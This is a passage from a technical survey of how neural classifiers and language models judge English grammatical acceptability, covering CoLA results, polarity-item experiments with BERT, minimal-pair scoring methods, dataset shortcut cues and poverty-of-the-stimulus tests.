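| Contrast | Unacceptable example | Sentences | Best classifier | GloVe classifier | Language model |
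|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Bo the book read. | 500 | 0.650 | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Question word and its gap | What did John fry the potato? | 520 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.601 |
| Verbs that can drop the agent | The bubble blew. | 182 | 0.449 | 0.614 | 0.270 |
| Subject-verb agreement | My friend have to go. | 676 | 0.302 | 0.277 | 0.599 |
| Reflexive pronouns | I amused yourself. | 144 | −0.020 | 0.150 | 0.152 |

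The score of 0.000 means that the best classifier accepted questions like "What did John fry the potato?" as often as questions like "What did John fry?" The language model, with only a fitted threshold, scored 0.601, probably because a second object after "fry" is unexpected. The best classifier's word vectors came from this language model, so the information needed to tell the two kinds of question apart was probably available at an early stage. Either the encoder discarded it, or training on CoLA did not teach the classifier to use it.

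Warstadt and colleagues suspect that the results depend on which kinds of sentences CoLA contains. The classifiers beat the language model on verbs like "pop" and "blew", and CoLA has many sentences about which arguments a verb allows. The classifiers did badly on agreement, and the researchers estimate that only about 6% of CoLA's examples contain wrong word forms. The agreement result still surprised them, because earlier work had shown that networks of this type can easily learn to spot such errors. The question-word result fits their explanation only if CoLA's many unacceptable questions rarely contain an error as crude as the one in "What did John fry the potato?" That seems plausible, since linguists have little reason to discuss such sentences at length.

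A classifier's overall CoLA score also poorly predicted its performance on these contrasts. The GloVe classifier scored lower on CoLA than the best classifier but was almost perfect on word order.

Newer and much larger models do far better on some of this material. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4, among others, on 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences. GPT-4 got every English item right on parasitic gaps, in which one question word belongs to two verbs, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" On questions in which one question word belongs to both halves of a coordination ("What did Kim buy and Lee sell?"), it got 83% right in English but only 29% in Norwegian. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test covering 50 phenomena, found that overall accuracy was high but models still had difficulty with moved phrases and with binding, the rules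 for what pronouns and reflexives can refer to. The 2018 classifiers also did worst on question words and reflexives.

### "Any" and "ever" in nine environments

None of these tests controlled what the classifier had been taught. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) controlled this for one area of English grammar in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*. They studied negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar environment. For example, "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word that makes the item possible, here "n't", is its *licensor*. The item must also be in the licensor's *scope*, the part of the sentence it applies to, which is why "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable.

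The study covers nine licensing environments: "not", "no", adverbs such as "rarely", "only", conditionals, quantifiers such as "every", superlatives, embedded questions with "whether", and simple yes-or-no questions. According to one popular theory, licensors all reverse inferences. "I have been to Paris" implies "I have been to France", while "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris". But the theory does not account for questions or "only", and linguists have not agreed on any property that all nine environments share. This makes the environments a good test of whether a classifier learns one rule or nine separate ones, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the ninth environment may not follow from the other eight.

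Warstadt, Cao and colleagues generated about 136,000 sentences from templates. Each template varies three yes-or-no features: whether there is a licensor, whether there is a polarity item, and whether the item is in the licensor's scope. Where a licensor or polarity item is absent, a similar word takes its place, such as "that" for "whether" or "often" for "ever". The result is a 2×2×2 design with eight sentences:

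| Sentence | Licensor | Polarity item | In scope | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. | yes | yes | no | **no** |
| Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. | yes | no | no | yes |
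| Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | no | yes | yes | **no** |
| Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. | no | no | yes | yes |
| Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. | no | no | no | yes |

A sentence is acceptable if it has no polarity item, or if it has a licensor with the polarity item in its scope. The eight sentences contain five minimal pairs. Three differ in the polarity item, one in the licensor and one in scope. Simple questions have only four sentences and two pairs, because the whole sentence is always in scope.

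The researchers fine-tuned the larger BERT on CoLA, the tested environment alone, each of the other eight separately, those eight together, or all nine. Each environment had 10,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. In every setting, BERT beat a classifier that ignores word order.

BERT's MCC was 1.0 in all nine environments when it was trained on the tested environment alone. When it was trained on the other eight instead, its MCC was lower in every environment. It stayed above 0.9 for some, including conditionals and "not", but was only 0.58 for simple questions. Training on CoLA gave lower scores than training on the generated sentences in most environments.

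A classifier that rejected every sentence with "any" or "ever" would get seven of the eight sentences right, for an MCC of 0.77. One that accepted a polarity item whenever the sentence contained a licensor anywhere would also get seven right, for an MCC of 0.75. A score above 0.9 on a withheld environment is therefore good evidence that BERT took both licensors and scope into account there.

The score on simple questions suggests the opposite. The four sentences follow this pattern:

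- Has the guy worked with any teenagers? (acceptable)
- Has the guy worked with the teenagers? (acceptable)
- The guy has worked with any teenagers. (unacceptable)
- The guy has worked with the teenagers. (acceptable)

A classifier that rejected both sentences with "any" would get three of the four right. With TP = 2, FN = 1, TN = 1 and FP = 0, its MCC would be 2/√12, or 0.58, the same as BERT's. Other combinations of errors could also give this score, but this one has a plausible explanation. In an embedded question, "whether" signals that "any" is possible. In a simple question, the only signals are the position of "has" and the question mark, and the training sentences from the other environments give the classifier little reason to treat these as licensors.

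Twenty people rated each of 500 test sentences, and the majority accepted 96% of the simple questions that were meant to be acceptable, so unclear sentences don't explain the failures on those questions. The majority accepted only 55% of the sentences with quantifiers that were meant to be acceptable, such as "Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children". A low score on quantifiers would therefore be weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier.

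Even the classifiers with perfect scores may not have learned the full rule. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues also tested BERT on 104 handwritten sentences from another study. In some of these, the polarity item comes after the licensor but outside its scope, a condition missing from the generated data. For example, in "The guests that no waiter liked have ever returned", "no" applies only inside the relative clause. BERT did better on the handwritten set when trained on CoLA than when trained on the generated sentences. One possible reason is that word order was often enough to identify scope violations in the generated data, so a classifier could score 1.0 by checking whether the licensor came first.

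The experiment also withheld environments only from the labelled sentences. BERT's pretraining text almost certainly included many conditionals with "any". Its high score on them shows that labels for eight environments were enough for it to apply what it had learned about a ninth in pretraining, but doesn't show that it learned the ninth from the other eight.

### Ranking a pair and labelling its sentences

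Warstadt, Cao and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned classifiers on minimal pairs in two ways. For each pair, let p(a) and p(u) be the probabilities of "acceptable" that a classifier gives to the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, respectively. The usual cut-off for the label "acceptable" is 0.5.

- **Absolute scoring** counts a pair as correct if the classifier labels both sentences correctly, so p(a) > 0.5 and p(u) < 0.5.
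- **Gradient scoring** counts a pair as correct if p(a) > p(u).

Suppose a classifier gives "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" a 0.92 probability of being acceptable and "Mary has eaten any cookies" 0.71. Gradient scoring counts the pair as correct because the classifier ranks the two sentences in the right order, but absolute scoring counts it as wrong because the classifier labels both "acceptable". If the classifier did the same on every pair, it would score 100% under gradient scoring and 0% under absolute scoring.

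Moving the cut-off to 0.8 would fix this pair, but a single cut-off may not work for every pair. If the classifier gives the acceptable sentence in a second pair 0.40 and the unacceptable one 0.15, it ranks that pair correctly too. But the unacceptable sentence in the first pair, at 0.71, scores higher than the acceptable one in the second. Gradient scoring compares sentences only within a pair, so it cannot detect this problem.

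Real models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues scored Dutch sentences by the average log-probability per token that Google's language model Gemma-2-9B assigned to them. The acceptable sentence scored higher in 86% of minimal pairs, but only 63% of the time when they compared every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one. A probe they trained on corrupted English text did slightly worse on the pairs (84%) but better across all sentences (73%).

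Judging one sentence at a time may also be harder for people. The students who checked CoLA's labels agreed with them less often than participants in an earlier study did with published judgments. Warstadt and colleagues note that the earlier participants chose between two sentences, which is arguably easier.

A CoLA classifier labels single sentences, so absolute scoring is closer to its task. Gradient scoring is better at detecting whether a classifier responds to a contrast, even if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

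### Where the five methods disagree

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues compared these two pair scores with three other methods. The first was the MCC on single sentences. In the second, they hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair and checked which word BERT gave a higher probability without fine-tuning for acceptability. In the third, they trained probes to predict from BERT's frozen vectors whether a sentence had a licensor, a polarity item, and an item in the licensor's scope.

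| Method | BERT's result |
|---|---|
| Labels for single sentences | MCC of 1.0 after training on the tested environment, as low as 0.58 after training on the other eight |
| Absolute scoring of pairs | Nearly perfect when the pair differs in the polarity item, lower when it differs in the licensor or scope |
| Gradient scoring of pairs | Nearly perfect for all three kinds of pair, in nearly all environments |
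| Choosing the hidden word | 76% to 93% correct for polarity items; for licensors, high with conditionals, "not" and "only", low with quantifiers and superlatives |
| Probes on frozen vectors | Nearly perfect for the presence of a licensor, uneven for scope |

BERT gets nearly perfect gradient scores on these words, but absolute scoring shows that many of its labels are still wrong. The two scores differ mostly on pairs that vary the licensor or scope. This is consistent with a classifier that accepts or rejects sentences with "any" too often but still gives the acceptable sentence in a pair a somewhat higher probability.

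The probe results suggest that scope is the main weakness. Scope scores were especially low when the researchers fine-tuned BERT on eight environments and tested it on superlatives, quantifiers or adverbs. The near-perfect result for licensors is less impressive, because a probe on simple word vectors did just as well. Words like "not" and "rarely" may have similar vectors simply because they often occur near "any".

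BERT may have had what it needed to judge the sentences despite the low scope scores. The probe must also classify whether "often" is in the scope of "whether", which does not affect acceptability. A classifier could ignore scope in all sentences without a polarity item and still label every sentence correctly.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later found another mismatch between probe results and scores on minimal pairs. How well probes recovered a sentence's structure from a model's vectors did not explain the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of generated English minimal pairs.

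Warstadt, Cao and colleagues also tried training BERT either to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to assign detailed grammatical categories to words before training it on the acceptability task. Neither improved its acceptability judgments, even though an earlier study had found that training on sentence structure helped a smaller network with polarity items.

### Withholding evidence from pretraining

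To find out whether a network can work out one construction from others, researchers have to control its pretraining as well. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed from a pretraining corpus the sentences that directly illustrate a given construction. Language models trained on the filtered corpus still learned to prefer the acceptable sentences in BLiMP's pairs, and accuracy generally fell only modestly, so the models must have learned from other kinds of sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this study.

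Dai and colleagues tried to identify those sentences for 15 phenomena. They trained small language models, with about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each training sentence, they estimated how much giving it more weight would change the model's preference for the acceptable sentences in a sample of BLiMP pairs. They then set aside the sentences that directly illustrate the phenomenon, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the model without those 60,000.

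Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on other pairs of the same type more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test pairs than the random ones did, but they were much more likely to have a partly similar structure.

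The help was also fairly specific. Removing the sentences that supported one phenomenon lowered scores on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points. On average, scores fell by 2.2 points on other phenomena in the same broad category, such as agreement, and by 0.4 points on those in different categories. If the model used one general sense of grammaticality for all constructions, the damage would probably have spread more widely.

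These results probably overstate how much a typical construction depends on related ones. The largest losses were generally for phenomena that the models had not learned well to begin with. On one of them, main-clause questions, the full model chose the acceptable sentence only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The pairs used to find influential sentences came from the same templates as the test pairs, so some of those sentences may have helped with the templates rather than the construction. Dai and colleagues also cite several studies in which models failed to extend what they had learned to particular constructions.

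Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found signs of a more general distinction in what models have already learned. They tested 25 pretrained language models with a very simple probe. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences in one BLiMP set, μ₁, and that of the ungrammatical sentences, μ₀, and computes the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

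Once the vectors are centred, the probe labels a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. If different violations shift the vectors in roughly the same direction, a θ computed from agreement errors should also detect errors with, say, polarity items.

Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested each probe on all 40. On average, 56% of the combinations succeeded, ranging from 8% for the smallest model, with 14 million weights, to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate hardly changed when they left out combinations in which both sets concerned the same phenomenon. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the probe used the vector at the end of the sentence. Part of this difference arises because sentences that illustrate the same phenomenon also tend to have similar words and lengths.

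To count as successful, a probe only had to do significantly better than one fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The probes also used a fixed cut-off, and Li and Kim found that accuracy measured this way was generally lower than on minimal pairs. The larger models thus seem to have a shared direction for many kinds of violation, but it may be too weak to label individual sentences reliably. Fine-tuning could strengthen this direction, or it could instead teach the classifier a cue that works only for the constructions in the training set.

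## Why the training sentences leave the rule undecided

An acceptability classifier learns from a finite list of labelled sentences but has to judge every other sentence too, and more than one rule always fits the list. Most of the incorrect rules are harmless, such as English grammar with an exception for one rare word. An incorrect rule matters when it is simple enough for a network to find and differs from English grammar on sentences that people use.

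### Two rules for agreement

A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject, which in most sentences is also the nearest noun before the verb. A classifier could therefore compare the verb with the nearest noun without analyzing the sentence's structure.

| Sentence | Label | Subject rule | Nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is on the table. | acceptable | accepts | accepts |
| The key are on the table. | unacceptable | rejects | rejects |
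| The key to the cabinet is on the table. | acceptable | accepts | accepts |
| The key to the cabinets is on the table. | acceptable | accepts | **rejects** |
| The key to the cabinets are on the table. | unacceptable | rejects | **accepts** |

The two rules predict different labels only for the last two sentences. If the training set has no sentences like these, both rules fit it perfectly, and the classifier's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

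A test set from the same sources is unlikely to show which rule the classifier learned. Suppose that the acceptability of 1,000 test sentences depends on subject-verb agreement, and that 50 of them have a noun of the other number between the subject and the verb. The two rules disagree only on those 50, so the nearest-noun rule gets them all wrong but still has an accuracy of 95% on the whole set. With CoLA's balance of labels, its MCC would be about 0.88. In general, if the two rules disagree on a share q of the test sentences, the wrong rule has an accuracy of 1 − q. A larger test set from the same sources would measure q more precisely but would not increase it.

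The PhD students' majority verdict differed from 13% of the CoLA labels they checked, so a researcher could easily attribute a 5% error rate to noisy labels, even though all 50 errors have the same cause.

Testing on other publications helps show which rule a classifier learned only if the rules give different answers more often there. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) argues that to do well on CoLA's out-of-domain sentences, a classifier needs a general ability to recognise unacceptable English, and not just the rules described in the training publications. This is right about rules tied to particular publications, but the nearest-noun rule would do just as well on a new textbook if intervening nouns were as rare there as in the training publications.

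If 5% of the training sentences also had such nouns, the data would no longer leave the rule strictly undecided, because the nearest-noun rule would fail on that 5%. A network with 100 million weights could still fit the data by following the nearest-noun rule and memorising the exceptions. It would then make the same errors on new sentences as before.

Random sampling is a poor way to collect sentences that distinguish one rule from another. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes each text by a long list of yes-or-no features and calls two texts neighbours if they differ in only one. Twenty features give about a million combinations. If all were equally common, a given combination would have about a 15% chance of having at least one neighbour among 8,551 training sentences, and with 30 features the chance would be close to zero. Without neighbours, a sample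 rarely shows which features change the label. A rule that ignores many features can then fit the sample perfectly, and a learner that favours simple rules will tend to find it.

CoLA rules out more wrong rules than a random sample of sentences would, because it has many nearly identical pairs like "Betsy buttered the toast" (acceptable) and "Betsy buttered at the toast" (unacceptable). No rule that ignores "at" can fit both labels. But linguists write such pairs only for the contrasts they want to discuss.

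### How thinly CoLA covers each construction

Warstadt and colleagues estimate that about 6% of CoLA's examples contain wrong word forms, which would be roughly 510 training sentences. Only some of these are agreement errors, since the category also includes errors like "should leaving". If one in 20 of the 510 had a noun between the subject and verb that differed in number from the subject, about 26 unacceptable sentences would contradict the nearest-noun rule.

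Other constructions are in a similar position. The table scales Warstadt and Bowman's counts for the development sentences to the full training set and to a sample of 300 sentences. The scaled figures are rough because half of the development sentences come from publications outside the training set.

| Construction | Example | In 1,043 development sentences | Estimate for 8,551 | Estimate for 300 |
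|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who you are. | 99 | 810 | 28 |
| Reflexive pronoun | Bo loves himself. | 60 | 490 | 17 |
| "Any" and similar words | I don't have any pie. | 29 | 240 | 8 |
| Question out of a phrase that blocks it | What was a picture of hanging on the wall? | 22 | 180 | 6 |
| Verbs like "seem" | Bo seemed to fly. | 19 | 160 | 5 |
| Clause as subject | That Bo won is odd. | 15 | 120 | 4 |

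About 240 sentences with "any" and similar words would have to cover all nine licensing environments, with these words both inside and outside the licensor's scope. The controlled experiment on these words used 10,000 training sentences for each environment.

Some constructions also tend to occur together. Coordination and ellipsis have a correlation of 0.63 across the development sentences. When a sentence with both is unacceptable, its label does not show which is at fault. Only sentences with just one of them can show this, and the correlation makes those scarce.

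### What a classifier learns from 300 examples

CoLA classifiers still do far better than one would expect from such small numbers. Warstadt and colleagues drew random training sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sentences from the full 8,551. They trained 20 classifiers on each set with their best frozen encoder and scored them on the whole development set. MCC rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sentences, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. It dipped slightly between 1,000 and 3,000, which they attribute to the random choice of sentences.

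The researchers think ten times as much data might improve the classifiers considerably. But 300 sentences were enough for much of what the classifiers learned, so the researchers believe a classifier mainly learns from the labels how to use information already in the encoder.

Based on the counts above, a sample of 300 sentences has perhaps eight with words like "any" and four with a clause as subject. That is too few to teach a classifier the rules for either from scratch, so whatever it gets right about them must come largely from pretraining.

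But classifiers can learn more from labels than this reading implies. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-type encoders on books and Wikipedia with the words in every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned them on ordinary CoLA sentences. These encoders had an average MCC of 0.31, compared with 0.52 for encoders pretrained on normal text. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.21, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, an encoder pretrained on almost no normal English word order did about as well as the best classifier of 2018. It must have learned much of its word order from the 8,551 labelled sentences.

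Besides grammar, an encoder learns in pretraining which words tend to occur together, which events are plausible and how textbooks are written. If 300 labels are enough to connect a grammatical feature to the output layer, they may also be enough to connect one of these other features, provided it predicts the labels.

### Recognising the source

Among CoLA's 17 in-domain sources, the share of sentences labelled acceptable ranges from 59.2% in an article on comparatives to 84.5% in an introductory textbook. Some sources should be easy to recognise from their sentences. The article on comparatives, for instance, discusses sentences of the form "The more …, the more …".

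A classifier that recognised every sentence's source and used nothing else would gain very little. More than half of the sentences in each source are acceptable, so it would get its highest accuracy by accepting everything, which gives an MCC of 0. Accepting only sentences from the five sources with the highest shares of acceptable sentences would raise its MCC to about 0.10, going by the published counts.

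The source would be more useful for borderline sentences. Based on the source alone, the odds that a sentence is acceptable are about 5.5 to 1 for the textbook and 1.5 to 1 for the article on comparatives. Evidence of an error would therefore have to be nearly four times as strong for a textbook sentence as for one from the article to make rejection the better guess. Adjusting for the source in this way would be useless or harmful on a new publication, so it may account for a little of the drop on out-of-domain sentences.

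### Words that predict a label

Single words can also become cues. Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. They use a simple model to show how such information gets into a dataset anyway. Suppose that a word is equally common in acceptable and unacceptable sentences, but that whoever collects the data discards an unacceptable sentence containing it with probability r. Of every two sentences with the word, the acceptable one stays and the other stays with probability 1 − r. The acceptable share among sentences with the word is then

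1 / (2 − r)

which is 67% when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 67%. A test set collected in the same way has the same skew, so a classifier that relies on the word gains on the test set too.

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word carries no information. Then:

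z = (p − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

They applied it to datasets with balanced labels. For CoLA, the natural value of p₀ is the overall acceptable share, 0.705. Take an invented word, "blick", that occurs in 40 sentences, half of them acceptable:

z = (0.5 − 0.705) / √(0.705 × 0.295 / 40) = −0.205 / 0.072 ≈ −2.8

A value this far from zero would arise by chance for about one word in 220. Because the test runs on every word in the vocabulary, four or five of every 1,000 uninformative words as common as "blick" would deviate as much. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a much stricter limit, a z of about 5 for the 28,000 words of SNLI, a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. "Blick" falls well short of that. If it appeared in 160 sentences with the same 50% share, its z would be −5.7, far enough from zero to meet the limit.

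A word can become a cue for acceptability even when the sentences are well chosen. Suppose "Betsy" appeared only in 20 minimal pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. Half of its 40 sentences would be acceptable, so in a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, the name wouldn't help predict the label. But 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a name that linguists often use in minimal pairs becomes a weak sign of an unacceptable sentence.

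The test detects a correlation but cannot show that a classifier would be wrong to use it. For example, CoLA labels "many evidence was provided" unacceptable, and a classifier that rejects every sentence containing "many evidence" is applying a rule of English.

Networks do respond to such words. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned classifiers inputs of a single word. On SNLI, a label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z for that label than for words with low z. On a similar dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was only 2 points. CoLA is closer in size to the smaller dataset, so word cues may have a modest effect there too. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and classifiers may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

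### Word patterns in CoLA

In *ShortcutLens*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched CoLA for slightly more complex cues. Each pattern is one word or two words a fixed distance apart, and a part of speech such as "verb" can stand in for a word. They first kept only patterns that matched at least 50 sentences, at least 90% of which had the same label. Only two patterns remained, and both predicted "acceptable".

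One of the two patterns is a determiner such as "the", then any word, then "will", as in "The men will all leave". It matches ten development sentences, nine of them acceptable. At CoLA's average rate of acceptability, seven would be, so using the pattern could help a classifier get about two more of the 1,043 development sentences right.

Patterns that predict "unacceptable" are rarer still. When the minimum was lowered to 15 sentences, the search found the pattern of a comma followed by two words and "in". In 13 of its 15 matches, the two words are "this girl". All 13 are unacceptable, and most are variants of a single example. Only two of the 15 matches are in the development set, and the researcher who examined them thought the pattern could be ignored.

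Jin and colleagues also tried much looser limits, under which a pattern had to match at least ten sentences and at least 75% of those had to share a label. The resulting 754 patterns match 382 development sentences. A BERT-based classifier had an accuracy of 82.7% on the whole development set and 76.0% without those sentences, so it must have labelled about 94% of the 382 correctly. Jin and colleagues take the 6.7-point drop in accuracy as a sign of how much shortcuts inflate the score.

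That estimate is too high, because 75% is close to the 69% of development sentences that are acceptable. Among patterns that match ten sentences but have no connection to the label, more than a third would match at least eight acceptable ones. The selection also favours acceptable sentences, which CoLA classifiers usually label more accurately. The remaining sentences would therefore be harder even if the classifier used none of the patterns.

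A better test is to write sentences for which a pattern predicts the wrong label. Jin and colleagues added two such sentences to the development set: "The men will all." and "This week will a difficult one for us." Accuracy fell from 0.8274 to 0.8258, which matches 863 correct answers out of 1,043 before and 863 out of 1,045 after. The classifier therefore seems to have accepted both, assuming they ran it on the new sentences and did not simply count them as errors. By the same arithmetic, it rejected an acceptable sentence they had written to fit the "this girl" pattern. The patterns predict all three errors. But three sentences are very few, and the last one is 29 words long and repetitive, which might alone make a classifier reject it.

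### Classifiers without word order

Word cues seem to explain little of the scores on CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues trained a small network on the sum of the vectors of a sentence's words, which carries no information about their order. Its MCC was 0.063 in-domain and 0.096 out-of-domain.

That model was weak by later standards, but a much stronger one did no better. Sinha and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer encoder on normal text after removing the component that encodes each word's position. After fine-tuning, it was 83% accurate at judging whether film reviews are positive and 88% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, but its MCC on CoLA was 0.02. Even a large pretrained network can therefore get almost no usable information about CoLA's labels from the words without their order.

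Short word sequences give somewhat more information about acceptability. Warstadt and colleagues scored sentences by how common their two-word or three-word sequences are in a 100-million-word corpus, and used CoLA's labels only to set a threshold. The in-domain MCC was 0.09 for two-word sequences and 0.14 for three-word ones, still far below the scores of fine-tuned encoders.

Shuffling the words of test sentences gives more direct evidence about those encoders. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two related encoders on several GLUE tasks. For each task, they selected equal numbers of development examples with each label, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and kept the original label.

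| Change to the CoLA sentence | Agreement with the original label |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Two nouns swapped | 71.8% |
| Three-word chunks shuffled | 56.4% |
| Two-word chunks shuffled | 54.0% |
| Single words shuffled | 50.7% |

The 50.7% comes from the classifiers rejecting almost every shuffled sentence, not from guessing. Rejection matches the original label for the unacceptable half and contradicts it for the acceptable half, but it is the right response because shuffling usually makes a sentence unacceptable. On the other five yes-or-no tasks, the classifiers kept 76% to 89% of their answers after shuffling.

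CoLA classifiers therefore use word order. This rules out shortcuts based only on which words occur, but not the nearest-noun rule, which depends on word order and would also fail on shuffled sentences. A shuffled sentence usually breaks many rules at once, so a classifier can reject it without having learned any particular one. The results also fit a classifier that detects unlikely word sequences.

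### Probability and plausibility

Sentence probability is an obvious candidate for such a shortcut, because encoders learn in pretraining which words to expect and unacceptable sentences tend to be less probable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why it is nevertheless a poor substitute for grammar. In their model, a speaker chooses a message m and then usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. For a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical version s′ with a single error, this gives approximately:

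log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

Here c is roughly constant. Within a pair, P(m) cancels out and the grammatical sentence should be more probable. Between sentences with different messages, P(m) varies so much that it can hide the effect of the error. GPT-2, for instance, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

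Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on five English datasets, including CoLA. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical one outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

By a rough calculation, a figure of 75% corresponds to an MCC of at most 0.34 with CoLA's balance of labels, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The 2018 language model reached 0.25 in-domain. Fine-tuned encoders score between 0.6 and 0.7, so they must use much more than the probability of the whole sentence.

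Classifiers could still use probability as one of several cues. Pretraining on swapped words improves results on CoLA, which suggests that a cue for words that do not fit their surroundings is especially useful. This cue would often agree with grammar, but it would fail on unacceptable sentences in which each word fits its neighbours, such as CoLA's "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?", and on acceptable sentences with unusual wording.

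Pretrained models hold information about grammaticality that is separate from probability. Li and Kim trained some of their probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong direction. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with ordinary probes, and in some models it rose. This result shows only that the information is available in frozen language models. A classifier fine-tuned on CoLA may or may not rely on it, because CoLA's construction doesn't make probability and acceptability conflict as sharply as they do in Li and Kim's training sentences.

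Plausibility is harder to separate from probability, since an implausible sentence is usually also improbable. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that in minimal pairs, odd meanings can lower a sentence's probability just as grammatical errors do, so we cannot tell from a low probability which is responsible.

Li and Kim's probes were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. Li and Kim also fitted probes to other contrasts, such as plausible and implausible events or true and false statements. Only 11.5% of these probes worked on grammaticality, compared with 56% of probes fitted to a grammatical contrast. In frozen models, information about grammaticality therefore overlaps a little with information about these other contrasts but is mostly distinct from it.

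The noun swaps of Pham and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned classifiers may rely on plausibility. If the classifiers still rejected all the unacceptable sentences after the swap, they must have rejected more than half of the sentences that were originally acceptable. Pham and colleagues assume that swapping two nouns often changes the meaning but leaves the syntax intact. If so, many of these rejections would be due to plausibility. However, CoLA's sentences are short, and a swap can easily break their grammar, for example by turning "Bo read the book" into "Book read the Bo". Without human judgments of the swapped sentences, we cannot tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

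CoLA contains little evidence against a plausibility rule. Sentences such as "Kim persuaded it to rain" are both implausible and unacceptable, so the rule and the grammar predict the same label. Warstadt and colleagues left out examples that are odd only in meaning, which would have been direct evidence against the rule if they had been included and labeled "acceptable". A classifier that rejected Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense, would probably score only slightly lower on CoLA's test set.

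## Which of two fitting rules a pretrained model adopts

To measure a classifier's inductive bias, researchers write training sentences that both rules label correctly, fine-tune an encoder on them, and test the classifier on sentences to which the rules assign different labels. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus design, after Chomsky's argument that children reliably learn one kind of grammatical rule even though the sentences they hear also fit other kinds.

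### BERT and four rules of English

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, ran four such experiments with the larger BERT. Each contrasts a structural rule, which refers to clauses and subjects, with a linear rule, which refers only to word order. The examples below keep the structure of the study's sentences but change the words.

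| Task | Use | Label "yes" | Label "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | training | Has the girl who is singing met the boy? | Is the girl who singing has met the boy? |
| | test | Has the girl met the boy who is singing? | Is the girl has met the boy who singing? |
| Reflexives | training | The uncle that trusts himself writes to nurses. | The uncle that trusts themselves writes to nurses. |
| | test | The uncle that trusts nurses writes to himself. | The uncle that trusts nurses writes to themselves. |
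| "Any" | training | Guests who met the hosts won't bring any gifts. | Guests who met any hosts won't bring the gifts. |
| | test | Guests who won't meet any hosts bring the gifts. | Guests who won't meet the hosts bring any gifts. |
| Tense | training | The poet who wrote letters thanked a friend. | The poet who writes letters thanked a friend. |
| | test | The poet thanked a friend who wrote letters. | The poet thanked a friend who writes letters. |

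In the first three tasks, "yes" means that the sentence is acceptable, while in the fourth it means that the verb in the relative clause is in the past tense. Warstadt and Bowman added the fourth task because BERT may learn in pretraining which sentences are acceptable, and a classifier could then solve the acceptability tasks with a rule it already had. Nothing in pretraining rewards sorting sentences by the tense of their relative clauses, so the classifier has to form that rule from the ambiguous examples.

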